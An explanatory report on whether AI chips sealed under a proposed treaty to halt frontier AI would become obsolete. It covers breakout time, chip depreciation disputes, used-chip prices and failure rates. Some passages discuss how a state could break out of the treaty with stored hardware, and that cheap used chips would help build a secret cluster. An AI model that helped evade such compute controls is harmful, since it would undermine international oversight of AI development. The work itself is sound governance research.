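# Obsolescence of stored AI accelerators and its effect on breakout capacity

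## Why would the age of stored AI chips matter to an international agreement?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a computer chip built for the calculations used in artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, depends on very large numbers of these chips, so researchers who want governments to halt or slow its development usually start with ways to control them. Some proposals would take the chips out of use without destroying them. Owners would switch them off, seal them, or keep them apart from equipment they need, and inspectors would check that they stayed that way.

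Such an arrangement might last for years or even decades. A chip that was the best in the world when inspectors sealed it may be weak compared with newer chips by the time somebody breaks the seal. That could make the agreement safer over time, or it could make little difference if old chips remain good enough for a breakout. The answer affects how long the parties should guard stored hardware and how valuable it is to do so.

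### What the chips do

To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text or other data through it and gradually adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Companies that amass more computing power can produce better models, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

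Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents rather than by the number of chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, up to 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, whatever chip supplies it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use this unit throughout *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They concede that other features, such as fast memory, also matter to training, but they consider speed more important.

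Frontier training requires many chips because a small number would take years to finish. Scher and colleagues calculate that one H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming it runs at half its top speed and uses 8-bit numbers, which it handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s would take two years, and 10,000 would take 1.2 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is not large. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 10,000 chips would take about four months.

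The chips also have to work as one machine. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk about an earlier version of the draft, describes a standard training method in which groups of, say, 64 chips each work through a different batch of data. After every step, the groups exchange the corrections they have computed, which takes fast cables and switches. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, needs far less traffic between groups. The chips also need a lot of power, since a single H100 draws about as much as an average American home. Loose accelerators in a warehouse therefore need fast networking and a large power supply before they can serve as a training cluster.

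### Why store chips instead of destroying them?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the existing chips because accelerators also run AI services that people already use, and continued access to them gives countries a reason to join an agreement. Destruction would be the safest course in one respect, since they estimate that a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain behind them.

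Storage is a reversible compromise for chips that inspectors cannot yet supervise well enough. Scher and colleagues expect that on-chip security mechanisms will need two to five years of development before they can be relied on against a capable state. Stored chips could return to permitted work once inspectors had such mechanisms.

Stored chips could also be used again for forbidden work. *Latent breakout capacity* is the frontier training a party could carry out if it put its stored hardware back into use. On the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, about 850 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow.

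*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity. For stored chips, it runs from the decision to break the agreement to the end of the forbidden training run, which limits how much warning the other parties could get. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses as its model the 2015 deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay calls for two to three years for AI, because the estimates are so rough that a supposed three years might turn out to be one. Breakout time matters in relation to what *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calls the response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance.

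A separation regime, which keeps accelerators apart from other parts they need, lengthens breakout time directly. Leaving aside preparation of data and code, the sum is simple:

breakout time = reassembly time + training time

An intact cluster of 10,000 H100s takes almost no time to reassemble and can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 1.2 days. If the network switches are under guard in another country and the owner needs six months to obtain replacements, breakout time rises to six months, although the owner has just as many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a milder version in which the chips keep working. For example, groups of 128 chips would keep fast links within each group but have only a slow connection to the outside, enough for inference but too slow for efficient large-scale training.

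The model for separation is nuclear de-alerting. A missile on alert can leave its silo within minutes of an order. To de-alert it, a government makes a physical change that takes time to undo, such as storing the warhead elsewhere or removing a part the missile needs to fly. A launch then takes hours, days or longer, and the other side may notice the preparations. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US strategic bombers off alert and sent their weapons into storage. One difference is that a properly maintained warhead threatens the same targets after ten years in storage, whereas an accelerator may by then be much worse than newer ones.

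### How one draft agreement would hold its chips

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition under US and Chinese leadership that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those above 10²² FLOP. Much of the hardware control depends on a threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any set of accelerators with more capacity or memory than that counts as a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between their host machines. The threshold is a compromise. A secret cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, and very few private individuals own that much hardware. A lower limit would be hard for inspectors to enforce.

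Governments would have 120 days to find all their covered clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities. They would file a register of every chip in those clusters, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one includes consolidation. Consolidation makes inspection practical, and Scher and colleagues add that it limits breakout, because other states can more easily watch chips in a few known places and disable them if necessary.

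Most of these chips would keep running under supervision. But if the coalition's technical body judges that inspectors cannot rule out forbidden use, the owner must power the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must continuously verify that it stays off. The draft sets no time limit on the shutdown and does not require anyone to remove parts, so a powered-off cluster could keep its cables, switches and cooling, and its reassembly time could be close to zero. A separation regime would go further than what Scher and colleagues propose.

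Under the proposed agreement, accelerators would remain controlled however old they were. Broken, defective and surplus ones would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that no one could repair them and use them in secret.

Other parts of the draft do take ageing into account. The coalition's Executive Council may cap annual chip production at a level that allows for replacing ageing chips and modest growth, but not for stockpiling. Sales of accelerators between member states carry a presumption of approval, while sales of chipmaking equipment need consensus. Scher and colleagues justify this difference on the grounds that the life cycle of an AI chip is "typically only a few years", while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. A state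 that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

### The obsolescence argument

The draft has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues describe a halt that may last decades. The pause in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, is shorter but still lasts five years. If accelerators really have useful lives of only a few years, stored chips might become obsolete during the halt, making much of the inspectors' work unnecessary.

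Suppose a party seals 100,000 H100s in the first year of an agreement. The stock can then only shrink, because some chips fail and controls on production and transfer keep the owner from replacing them. The remaining chips stay as fast as they were, while each new generation elsewhere is faster. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year (an illustration, not a forecast), a stock that made up a tenth of it at the start would make up about a third of one percent after five years. A state that broke out with such chips would be competing with rivals who had vastly more computing capacity. Its training run would take too long to win a lead, and it would face the full diplomatic consequences of breakout for a model that was ordinary by the time it was ready. As latent breakout capacity fades, the months that separation adds to breakout time protect the other parties from a smaller and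 smaller threat, until the parties can relax the guard or scrap the chips.

Commercial opinion gives this argument some support. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the hardware now filling data centers may be worthless in as little as three years. According to *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, three-year-old chips become economically obsolete even if they still function, because they compete with hardware such as Nvidia's GB200, which performs inference four to five times faster than the H100.

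But a government may still have a use for chips that are worthless to a cloud company. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth tracking down even though new ones will quickly outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the world's total. Ten thousand H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days in 2025 could do the same in 2035 if they still worked. Whether those chips would count as obsolete depends on which of the word's several meanings is used.

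### Four meanings of "obsolete"

An old chip may no longer work. David Bader, a professor of data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told CNN that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with around 5% of ordinary processors (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). If the 9% rate stayed constant and no chips were repaired, 62% of a stock would still work after five years. But Bader's figure is for chips in use, and much of their wear comes from the strain and heat of training, according to the same article. Stored chips avoid both, though they may deteriorate in other ways.

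A working chip can also become unprofitable. Its owner pays for electricity, space and staff, and may lose money running it once newer chips do the same job for less. This can take a while, because a chip no longer used for frontier training may still be useful for inference, and later for bulk scientific computing. Investors and accountants care most about this kind of obsolescence. It is a poor guide to breakout capacity, because a government that had decided to defy an international agreement would probably be willing to run its chips at a loss.

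A stored chip becomes outclassed when someone builds a better one, so how quickly this happens depends partly on the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose banning research into faster or more efficient AI chips and restricting advances in how factories make them. If those restrictions held, stored accelerators would fall behind much more slowly than accelerators have in an open market, and the obsolescence argument would be somewhat weaker under such a treaty.

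A stored chip can also become unable to run current software, even if the hardware still works. Accelerators depend on drivers, compilers and libraries, which their makers eventually stop updating for old models, and new programs may assume number formats or amounts of memory that an old chip lacks. How much this would hinder a breakout depends on preparation, since an owner could archive a full set of working programs when storing the chips. Engineers can also adapt some newer methods to older hardware.

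These kinds of obsolescence can arrive years apart. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) says a chip might stay competitive at the frontier for only one or two years but still justify depreciation over five or six, if enough buyers want it for less demanding work. Even the physical lifespan is in dispute. One expert in the CNN story expected chips to break down after about five to ten years of use, while an unnamed Google architect, cited in Princeton CITP's other post, estimated that GPUs last one to two years under normal AI workloads, and three at most. An H100 stored in 2026 and taken out in 2032 might work perfectly and still run every program from 2026, yet have no resale value and be far slower than its successors. These facts alone would not show whether ten thousand such chips were dangerous.

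## What did the dispute over GPU depreciation show about how fast accelerators lose value?

Most of what the public has heard about how long AI chips last comes from an argument about accounting. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. Investors, chipmakers and accountants have argued about it ever since, while the prices of chips launched in 2020 and 2022 have kept moving, often in directions that neither side predicted. This has produced fairly good evidence of what an owner can earn from an old chip, but only indirect evidence of what that chip can compute.

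### How a chip loses value on paper

A company that buys a chip for $40,000 does not report a $40,000 expense that year. It estimates how many years it will use the chip, which accountants call the useful life, and spreads the cost over those years. Under straight-line depreciation, the usual method, every year bears an equal share:

yearly charge = purchase price ÷ useful life

If a $40,000 chip is depreciated over three years, the annual charge is $13,333. Over six years, it is $6,667. The schedule also changes the book value, which is the price minus all the charges so far. After two years, the book value is $13,333 on the three-year schedule and $26,667 on the six-year schedule. After three years, it is zero or $20,000, even though the chip does the same work in both cases.

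For a company with 100,000 such chips, depreciating them over six years instead of three raises profit before tax by $667 million in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three. The total expense is $4 billion either way. But a company that buys more chips every year has more of them in their early years than their late ones, so the longer schedule raises its reported profits for as long as its purchases keep growing.

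US accounting rules give companies a lot of discretion over depreciation. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that the useful life must reflect how a company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can reach different figures for similar hardware and both comply. Instead of the straight-line method, companies can use a schedule with larger charges in the early years, which may be more accurate if a chip loses most of its resale value early. The rules treat a change in useful life as a new estimate, not the correction of an error, but the company must be able to support it.

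### The useful lives that companies chose

At the start of the decade, companies commonly depreciated servers over three years, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all did so. According to their annual reports, Amazon extended the period to four years in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024, Microsoft to four in mid-2020 and six in mid-2022, and Alphabet to four in 2021 and six in 2023. CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out Nvidia chips, has used six years since 2023. Meta's reports for 2023 and 2024, which Hudson Labs quotes, give a range of four to five years.

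In 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, giving the faster pace of AI development as a reason. Meta (2025) raised its estimate to 5.5 years and expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. According to Hudson Labs, the change ultimately reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income, or a dollar per share.

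These numbers cannot establish the lifespan of an H100. They cover broad classes of equipment, such as Meta's "servers and network assets", which include ordinary processors and switches as well as accelerators. Much of the lengthening also happened before accelerators dominated the companies' spending. Amazon and Meta drew opposite conclusions about similar hardware in the same year, so much of the difference must come from how each company plans to use it.

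### The case for two or three years

Burry estimated that companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his estimate that this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. He thinks the hardware needs replacing after two to three years, and he calculated the total by using that lifespan instead of the companies' schedules of four to six years. He called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". That charge is hard to reconcile with the accounting rules, but he could still be right about how long the chips last.

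*The Economist* had made a similar calculation in September 2025 for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. With a three-year life, their combined annual pre-tax profit would fall by $26 billion, or about 8%, Roytburg reports. A two-year life would double that reduction. If the chips lost value as fast as Nvidia brought out new ones, the companies' market value might fall by $4 trillion. Burry's total averages about $59 billion a year, more than twice *The Economist*'s three-year figure, presumably because it covers future years in which the companies would own far more hardware.

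Both calculations show how much money depends on the useful life, but they do not establish how long it is. To argue that it is short, the critics rely mainly on Nvidia's release cycle, which has shortened from about two years to one. Jim Morrow, the founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, finds it absurd that companies lengthened their depreciation schedules while the technology sped up. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, estimates the true economic life of a GPU at one to two years. The critics could also quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". He was promoting the new Blackwell generation over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

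Early resale prices were consistent with this view. By late 2025, three-year-old H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that National Law Review cites. Six-year straight-line depreciation would leave half the value after three years, so the systems lost value faster than the schedules assumed, though perhaps not by much.

The critics' argument holds only if buyers can get the better chip. Suppose a new chip does four times as much work as an old one and costs the same. If the new chip is available within a week, nobody should pay more than a quarter of its price for the old one, and the old one is worth even less than that because it uses more electricity per unit of work. But if the new chip is sold out for the next year, customers who need computing power now must buy an old chip or go without, so the old chip may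 hold its price even if it is much worse.

When people pointed out that customers still wanted H100s, Jarc replied that demand stayed high largely because a handful of companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost, and that it would fade when the money ran out. That would explain how a chip can be obsolete in his sense yet fully booked, but it also makes his estimate hard to test while the funding continues. Some of the critics had a financial interest too. Morrow told Roytburg that he held no long positions in technology, and he would gain if investors lost faith in it.

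### The case for six years or more

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they have seen the chips stay in use that long. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The A100 dates from 2020 and preceded the H100.

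Chips can last this long because their owners move them to easier work. According to Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a chip typically trains frontier models for its first two years. In years three and four it runs finished models for customers who want an immediate answer, and in years five and six it handles jobs that can wait, such as analysing large batches of documents overnight.

The original price also has little to do with whether an owner keeps a chip running, because that money is already spent. Running the chip pays as long as the rent exceeds the operating cost. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.2 kilowatts, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 12 cents an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions put the rent at $2.74 an hour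 in mid-October 2026. Staff, space and repairs add to the cost, but rents could fall a long way before switching the chip off made sense.

Whether an old chip is worth running also depends on whether its owner could replace it with a newer one. Electricity is now so scarce in many places that an old chip may be using power with which a more efficient chip could do more work. But new chips often cannot be installed in old buildings, because they need more power and cooling in each rack. Tom's Hardware gives power constraints and older infrastructure as reasons why old GPUs remain profitable.

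By October 2026 Huang had gone well beyond his company's earlier defence. He said in Berlin that the usual assumption of four years was out of date and that GPUs might last eight years or more, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. A Chinese account of the same remarks, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋定调，GPU能用8年* (2026) (roughly "Jensen Huang sets the tone: GPUs can last eight years"), gives his reasons: Nvidia's chips can run any kind of AI model, the company keeps improving the software for old chips, and there are enough potential buyers that an owner can always sell. He added that Nvidia had designed Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, to last seven to eight years.

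In March 2025 Huang wanted customers to replace their Hoppers. In October 2026 he wanted lenders to accept GPUs as collateral, and a chip that lasts eight years is much better collateral than one that lasts four. Neither remark alone is strong evidence of how long Nvidia believes its chips will hold their value. But Nvidia has also guaranteed the resale value of its chips in some financing deals, 凤凰网 reports, which helps companies like CoreWeave borrow more cheaply. The guarantees are better evidence, since Nvidia will lose money if the chips turn out to be worth less than it promised. They are still imperfect, because they also help Nvidia sell more chips today.

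Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that both camps treat three separate questions as one: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips too slowly, whether it needs to spend more than its depreciation charge to keep up with competitors, and whether its chips earn less than investors could have made elsewhere. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The fact that an old chip still works therefore does not prove that the accounts are right, nor does a company's quick replacement of its chips prove that the old ones were worthless.

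Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider could learn, and he published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta suited the exercise because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it owns, and because it does not rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret. But without rental prices, the value of its old chips is hard to check. Only Meta can estimate what a chip earns by ranking advertisements inside the company. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough about their fleets for investors to test each of his questions separately. Without such figures, the best outside evidence comes from companies that rent out or resell their chips.

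### What happened to prices

The price record is messy. Dealers and consultants collect much of it, often from advertisements rather than completed sales, and IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about the whole market from its figures. In one week, according to EconoTimes, the transaction index for the H100 stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% higher.

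A new A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023, and a used one sold for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, a fall of about 70% in three years, according to Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026). By then, the chip's book value would have been zero under a three-year depreciation schedule, 40% of its original price under a five-year schedule and 50% under a six-year schedule. The A100's actual loss of value was therefore between Burry's estimate and the technology companies'. Standard Mobile Company, which follows the used-hardware trade, expected the supply of second-hand GPUs to rise sharply as large companies cut their replacement cycle from five years to under three.

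Other series moved the opposite way over much of the same period. Barkr's index, which tracks resale prices worldwide and adjusts for the mix of chips on sale, is set at 100 for July 2024. It averaged about 108 in the last quarter of 2025 and reached 118.2 in March 2026. Yet hourly rents for the H100 had fallen 60 to 70% from their 2024 peak, according to the same report. Resale prices and rents can diverge because a buyer pays for all the income a chip is expected to earn, and the current rent is only partial evidence of that income. Some buyers also want chips for their own work and do not care about rental rates.

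Rents then recovered. By the spring of 2026, the biggest complaint was the shortage of GPUs to rent. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys both sides of the market, compares finding a cluster to rent with trying to buy drugs. In July, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used A100s and H100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

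In August CoreWeave disclosed that a customer had agreed to rent A100s into 2029. Defenders of long useful lives for GPUs now cite this contract most. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said prices for earlier generations were at or above where they had been years before. He had told CNBC in November 2025 that the company immediately re-rented a batch of H100s from an expired contract at 95% of the original price.

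The 2029 contract is real evidence because a customer has promised to pay, but it shows a little less than the headlines suggest. Although the A100 design will be nine years old in 2029, Nvidia kept selling A100s long after 2020, and one that CoreWeave bought in 2022 will be only seven. Intrator has also not said how much the customer will pay. The 95% figure for H100s describes one batch, and the executive who reported it runs a company that borrows against its chips.

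In September 2026, Silicon Data, a data firm, was reported to have found used B200s, from the Blackwell generation, selling for 158% of their original list price about a year after shipping. The source for this figure is 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary. The summary's title includes the claim that straight-line depreciation has clearly failed for AI accelerators. Silicon Data also found that the A100 and H100 were worth far more than they would be under three-year or five-year straight-line depreciation.

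That second finding may be weaker than it sounds. By September 2026 the A100 was six years old and the H100 about four. If Silicon Data counted from each chip's launch, the three-year and five-year lines had both reached zero for the A100, so any price would have been above them. For the H100, the three-year line was at zero and the five-year line at 20% of the original price. Either chip could therefore have sold above both lines after losing well over half its value.

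Elon Musk went further in October and said that H100s now rent for more than when they were new. This is hard to reconcile with the Barkr report unless rents roughly tripled after March or the comparison starts from an unusually low price. A safer conclusion is that H100s have held their value far better than Burry's estimate of two to three years implied. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use during its fourth year would bring in about $24,000 before costs, which is most of the $25,000 to $28,000 that Introl gives as the price of a new one in 2025.

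### How much of this is scarcity?

Buyers who pay 58% over the list price for a used B200 are mostly paying to have computing power now instead of waiting a long time for it. The chip is no faster than it was at launch, and a faster generation is on its way.

Another possible explanation for the high prices of old chips is that an hour on a GPU produces more value than before. The investor Gavin Baker infers this, according to 凤凰网, because GPU rents keep rising while the price of tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for AI, keeps falling. Better software gets more tokens out of the same chip, and better models make each token more useful. Musk similarly argues that a given amount of electricity yields more intelligence every year. If they are right, old chips are worth their high prices, and those prices should last.

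Long contracts allow a rough test of whether an hour of computing has become permanently more valuable. If it had, a customer should pay nearly as much per hour for five years as for five months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared short and long contracts in *Adding It Up*, using companies' own disclosures. Capacity on contracts of three to six months brings in about $40 million a year per megawatt of data center. Recent three-year contracts at the data-center company IREN bring in just over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The cost of building the data center, spread over five years, is $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt. Prices therefore move closer to the cost of building more capacity as contracts get longer, which is what one would expect if both sides thought the shortage would pass.

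Part of the gap comes from timing, because IREN signed its $9.7 million contract with Microsoft in November 2025, before the latest rise in rents. GPU owners also accept lower rents in exchange for five years of guaranteed income. I would still expect a much smaller gap if Baker's explanation were the main one.

By late November 2026 there were signs that the shortage was easing. SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and Anthropic had handed some chips back, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). New US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies were also freeing capacity for others. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say that some startups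 were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they did not need.

The main GPU rental price indexes had not yet turned down. On December 4, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, described rents as steady apart from a small dip after the new rules. In one index, a B200 rented for $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. At such rates, a cloud company could recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. But the report warns that Nvidia may soon supply more chips than data centers can install. It also says Nvidia has offered up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

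Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell through 2026 because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so AI companies were paying more for computing while charging less for what they made with it. Customers used more AI, but their spending slowed sharply. This is close to what Jarc described a year earlier. If investors stop covering the difference, rents on old chips could fall quickly.

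Scarcity therefore accounts for most of the rise in prices during 2026, and probably for all of the premium on used B200s. It cannot fully explain why six-year-old A100s have customers, because even in a shortage nobody rents a chip that is useless to them. Burry's estimate that these chips earn money for two to three years looks too short. Huang's estimate of eight years remains a forecast, since no AI accelerator of the current kind has yet been through eight years that included a glut.

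### Why a price is not a measure of computing power

A buyer who wants a chip for its income will pay roughly this much:

market value = future rents − future running costs, with a discount for delay and risk

In the formula, the chip's speed matters only through the rent, which depends on what else customers could hire and how badly they need computing power. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, which leaves the owner $2.24. If a glut halves the rent, the owner keeps 87 cents, and the chip is worth about 61% less to a buyer who expects the new rent to last, even though it runs as fast as before.

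Idle chips can lose financial value without losing much computing capacity. Morrow complained in 2025 that finished data centers in California and Virginia were waiting for grid connections, and that a $35 billion stack of GPUs without power lost a billion dollars a month. His figure implies a life of about three years. But under US rules, a company does not begin to depreciate equipment until it puts it into service. The accounts would therefore show no loss while the data center counted as under construction. An investor could reasonably side with Morrow, because the owner was missing the years in which the chips would earn most. A treaty inspector would care about how much training the chips could do once somebody connected the power, which the delay would have changed very little.

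A100s lost about 70% of their market value between 2023 and April 2026 without getting any slower. Each can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of what an H100 can. Ten thousand of them, running at half their top speed, would need about 7.4 days for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. Those chips would have cost $100 million to $150 million new in 2023, and $28 million to $45 million used in April 2026, without servers or networking.

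The fall in price would help anyone building a secret cluster. At $2,800 to $4,500 each, enough A100s to match one H100 cost roughly $9,000 to $14,000, which is about half the 2025 price of a new H100, or less. Commercial buyers demand that discount because old chips use more electricity and space for the same work and may not be worth running for much longer. These drawbacks would matter little to a government preparing a single training run.

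Today's prices would also change under an agreement. A ban on large training runs would lower rents by removing much of the demand for accelerators, while a cap on production would raise them. In a small example from November 2026, new US limits on Chinese customers put chips back on the rental market, though the chips themselves had not changed. A sealed chip cannot legally earn rent, so its market value would depend on the chance that inspectors would later release it, or on what a smuggler would pay.

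Customers still rent A100s in 2026, so the six-year-old chips still work and can run programs people want, at least where owners have kept the machines powered and maintained. High prices also mean that owners would lose a lot of money by sealing their chips, which affects how willing they would be to agree to it.

Of the measures Rajgopal compares, replacement value is the closest to what an inspector needs. It is the cost today of buying the same amount of useful work. He considers it a direct measure of technological obsolescence, but a rough one because chips differ in memory and energy use as well as speed. If replacement value falls by 90%, a rival can match a sealed stock for a tenth of its original cost, though the stock can still do as much training as before.

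## Do accelerators wear out while they sit in storage?

A chip can be used in a forbidden training run as long as it works, even if it has no resale value. If most stored accelerators failed within a few years, latent breakout capacity would disappear even without progress in hardware. In a July 2026 online debate about covert AI projects, one participant thought that most GPUs break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a secret project that could not buy replacements. Press reports often put the lifespan at one to three years. Nearly all the evidence concerns chips in use, so the claim needs testing on those chips first.

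### Where the short estimates come from

The figure of one to three years comes from the unnamed Google architect mentioned earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* took the remark from a post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor. Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's name.

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, tried to trace the original interview. He suspects it came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer analysts' questions. Such insiders have a reason to sound confident, and Goedecke points out that someone who knew Google's real failure rate could have stated it. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, repeated the claim in August and said lightly used GPUs last five years at most. The same article reports that Google still has seven- and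 eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization.

Other operators report long service. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. The industry blog ornncompute, in *On GPU Depreciation*, notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud retired machines with three older Nvidia models seven to nine years after the chips' launch. Azure may have installed many of them well after launch, so their working lives were probably shorter. These examples show that some chips last a long time, but estimating failure rates would require counts of individual chips, because a company can keep a service going for eight years while replacing many of the chips it runs on.

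### An interrupted training run is not a dead chip

The best-known count of failures comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and GPU problems caused 58.7% of the stops. That is about 246 stops, or 1.5% of the number of chips, which works out to 10% a year. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), general GPU faults caused 30.1% of the stops and failures of the chips' main memory caused 17.2%. Counting only those two categories gives about 8% a year. The 9% that people often derive from this run, which is also the rate David Bader gave CNN, falls between the two estimates.

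The calculation counts every stop as a dead chip, but the number of stops doesn't show how many chips died. The 16,384 chips had to finish each step together, so a single chip that returned an error or lost its connection could halt all the others, and many such faults disappear after a reset. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled the rest. Some of the affected GPUs may still have been broken, since software can leave a bad server out of the run until a technician gets to it.

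A chip can keep working after a serious error such as a memory fault. The H100, for example, has spare rows of memory. When a row goes bad, the chip marks it and permanently replaces it with a spare at the next reset. According to Nvidia's documentation, the A100 and H100 can make up to 512 such replacements, whereas earlier models could retire only 64 faulty pages of memory.

One faulty machine can also stop a run many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run if each server there held eight GPUs. Faulty GPU computation had once been the leading cause, but it fell to 7.4% of interruptions after engineers fixed particular faults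 and began isolating malfunctioning chips faster. These measures would have helped much less if the chips had mostly been wearing out.

### How many chips operators replace

Replacements are a better measure of dead chips. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, studied Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. In 895 days its operators replaced four A100s, all because they would not start. They replaced two H100s in 146 days because of memory faults that the spare rows could not repair. In annual terms:

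A100: 4 ÷ 448 ÷ 2.45 years = 0.36% a year

H100: 2 ÷ 608 ÷ 0.40 years = 0.82% a year

Over the same period the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, or about 3,700 for every chip replaced. If 9% of its chips had failed each year, Delta would have lost about 99 A100s and 22 H100s.

Six replacements are too few for a precise rate. Two failures in that time are statistically compatible with a true H100 rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 3% a year. Delta's chips were also under light stress. Liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C on average, they were busy only 41 to 51% of the time, and none of them was old. Cui and colleagues did not count chips that the operators replaced during initial testing, when errors were about ten times as frequent. A company that runs hot, air-cooled servers day and night for five years could have a considerably higher failure rate.

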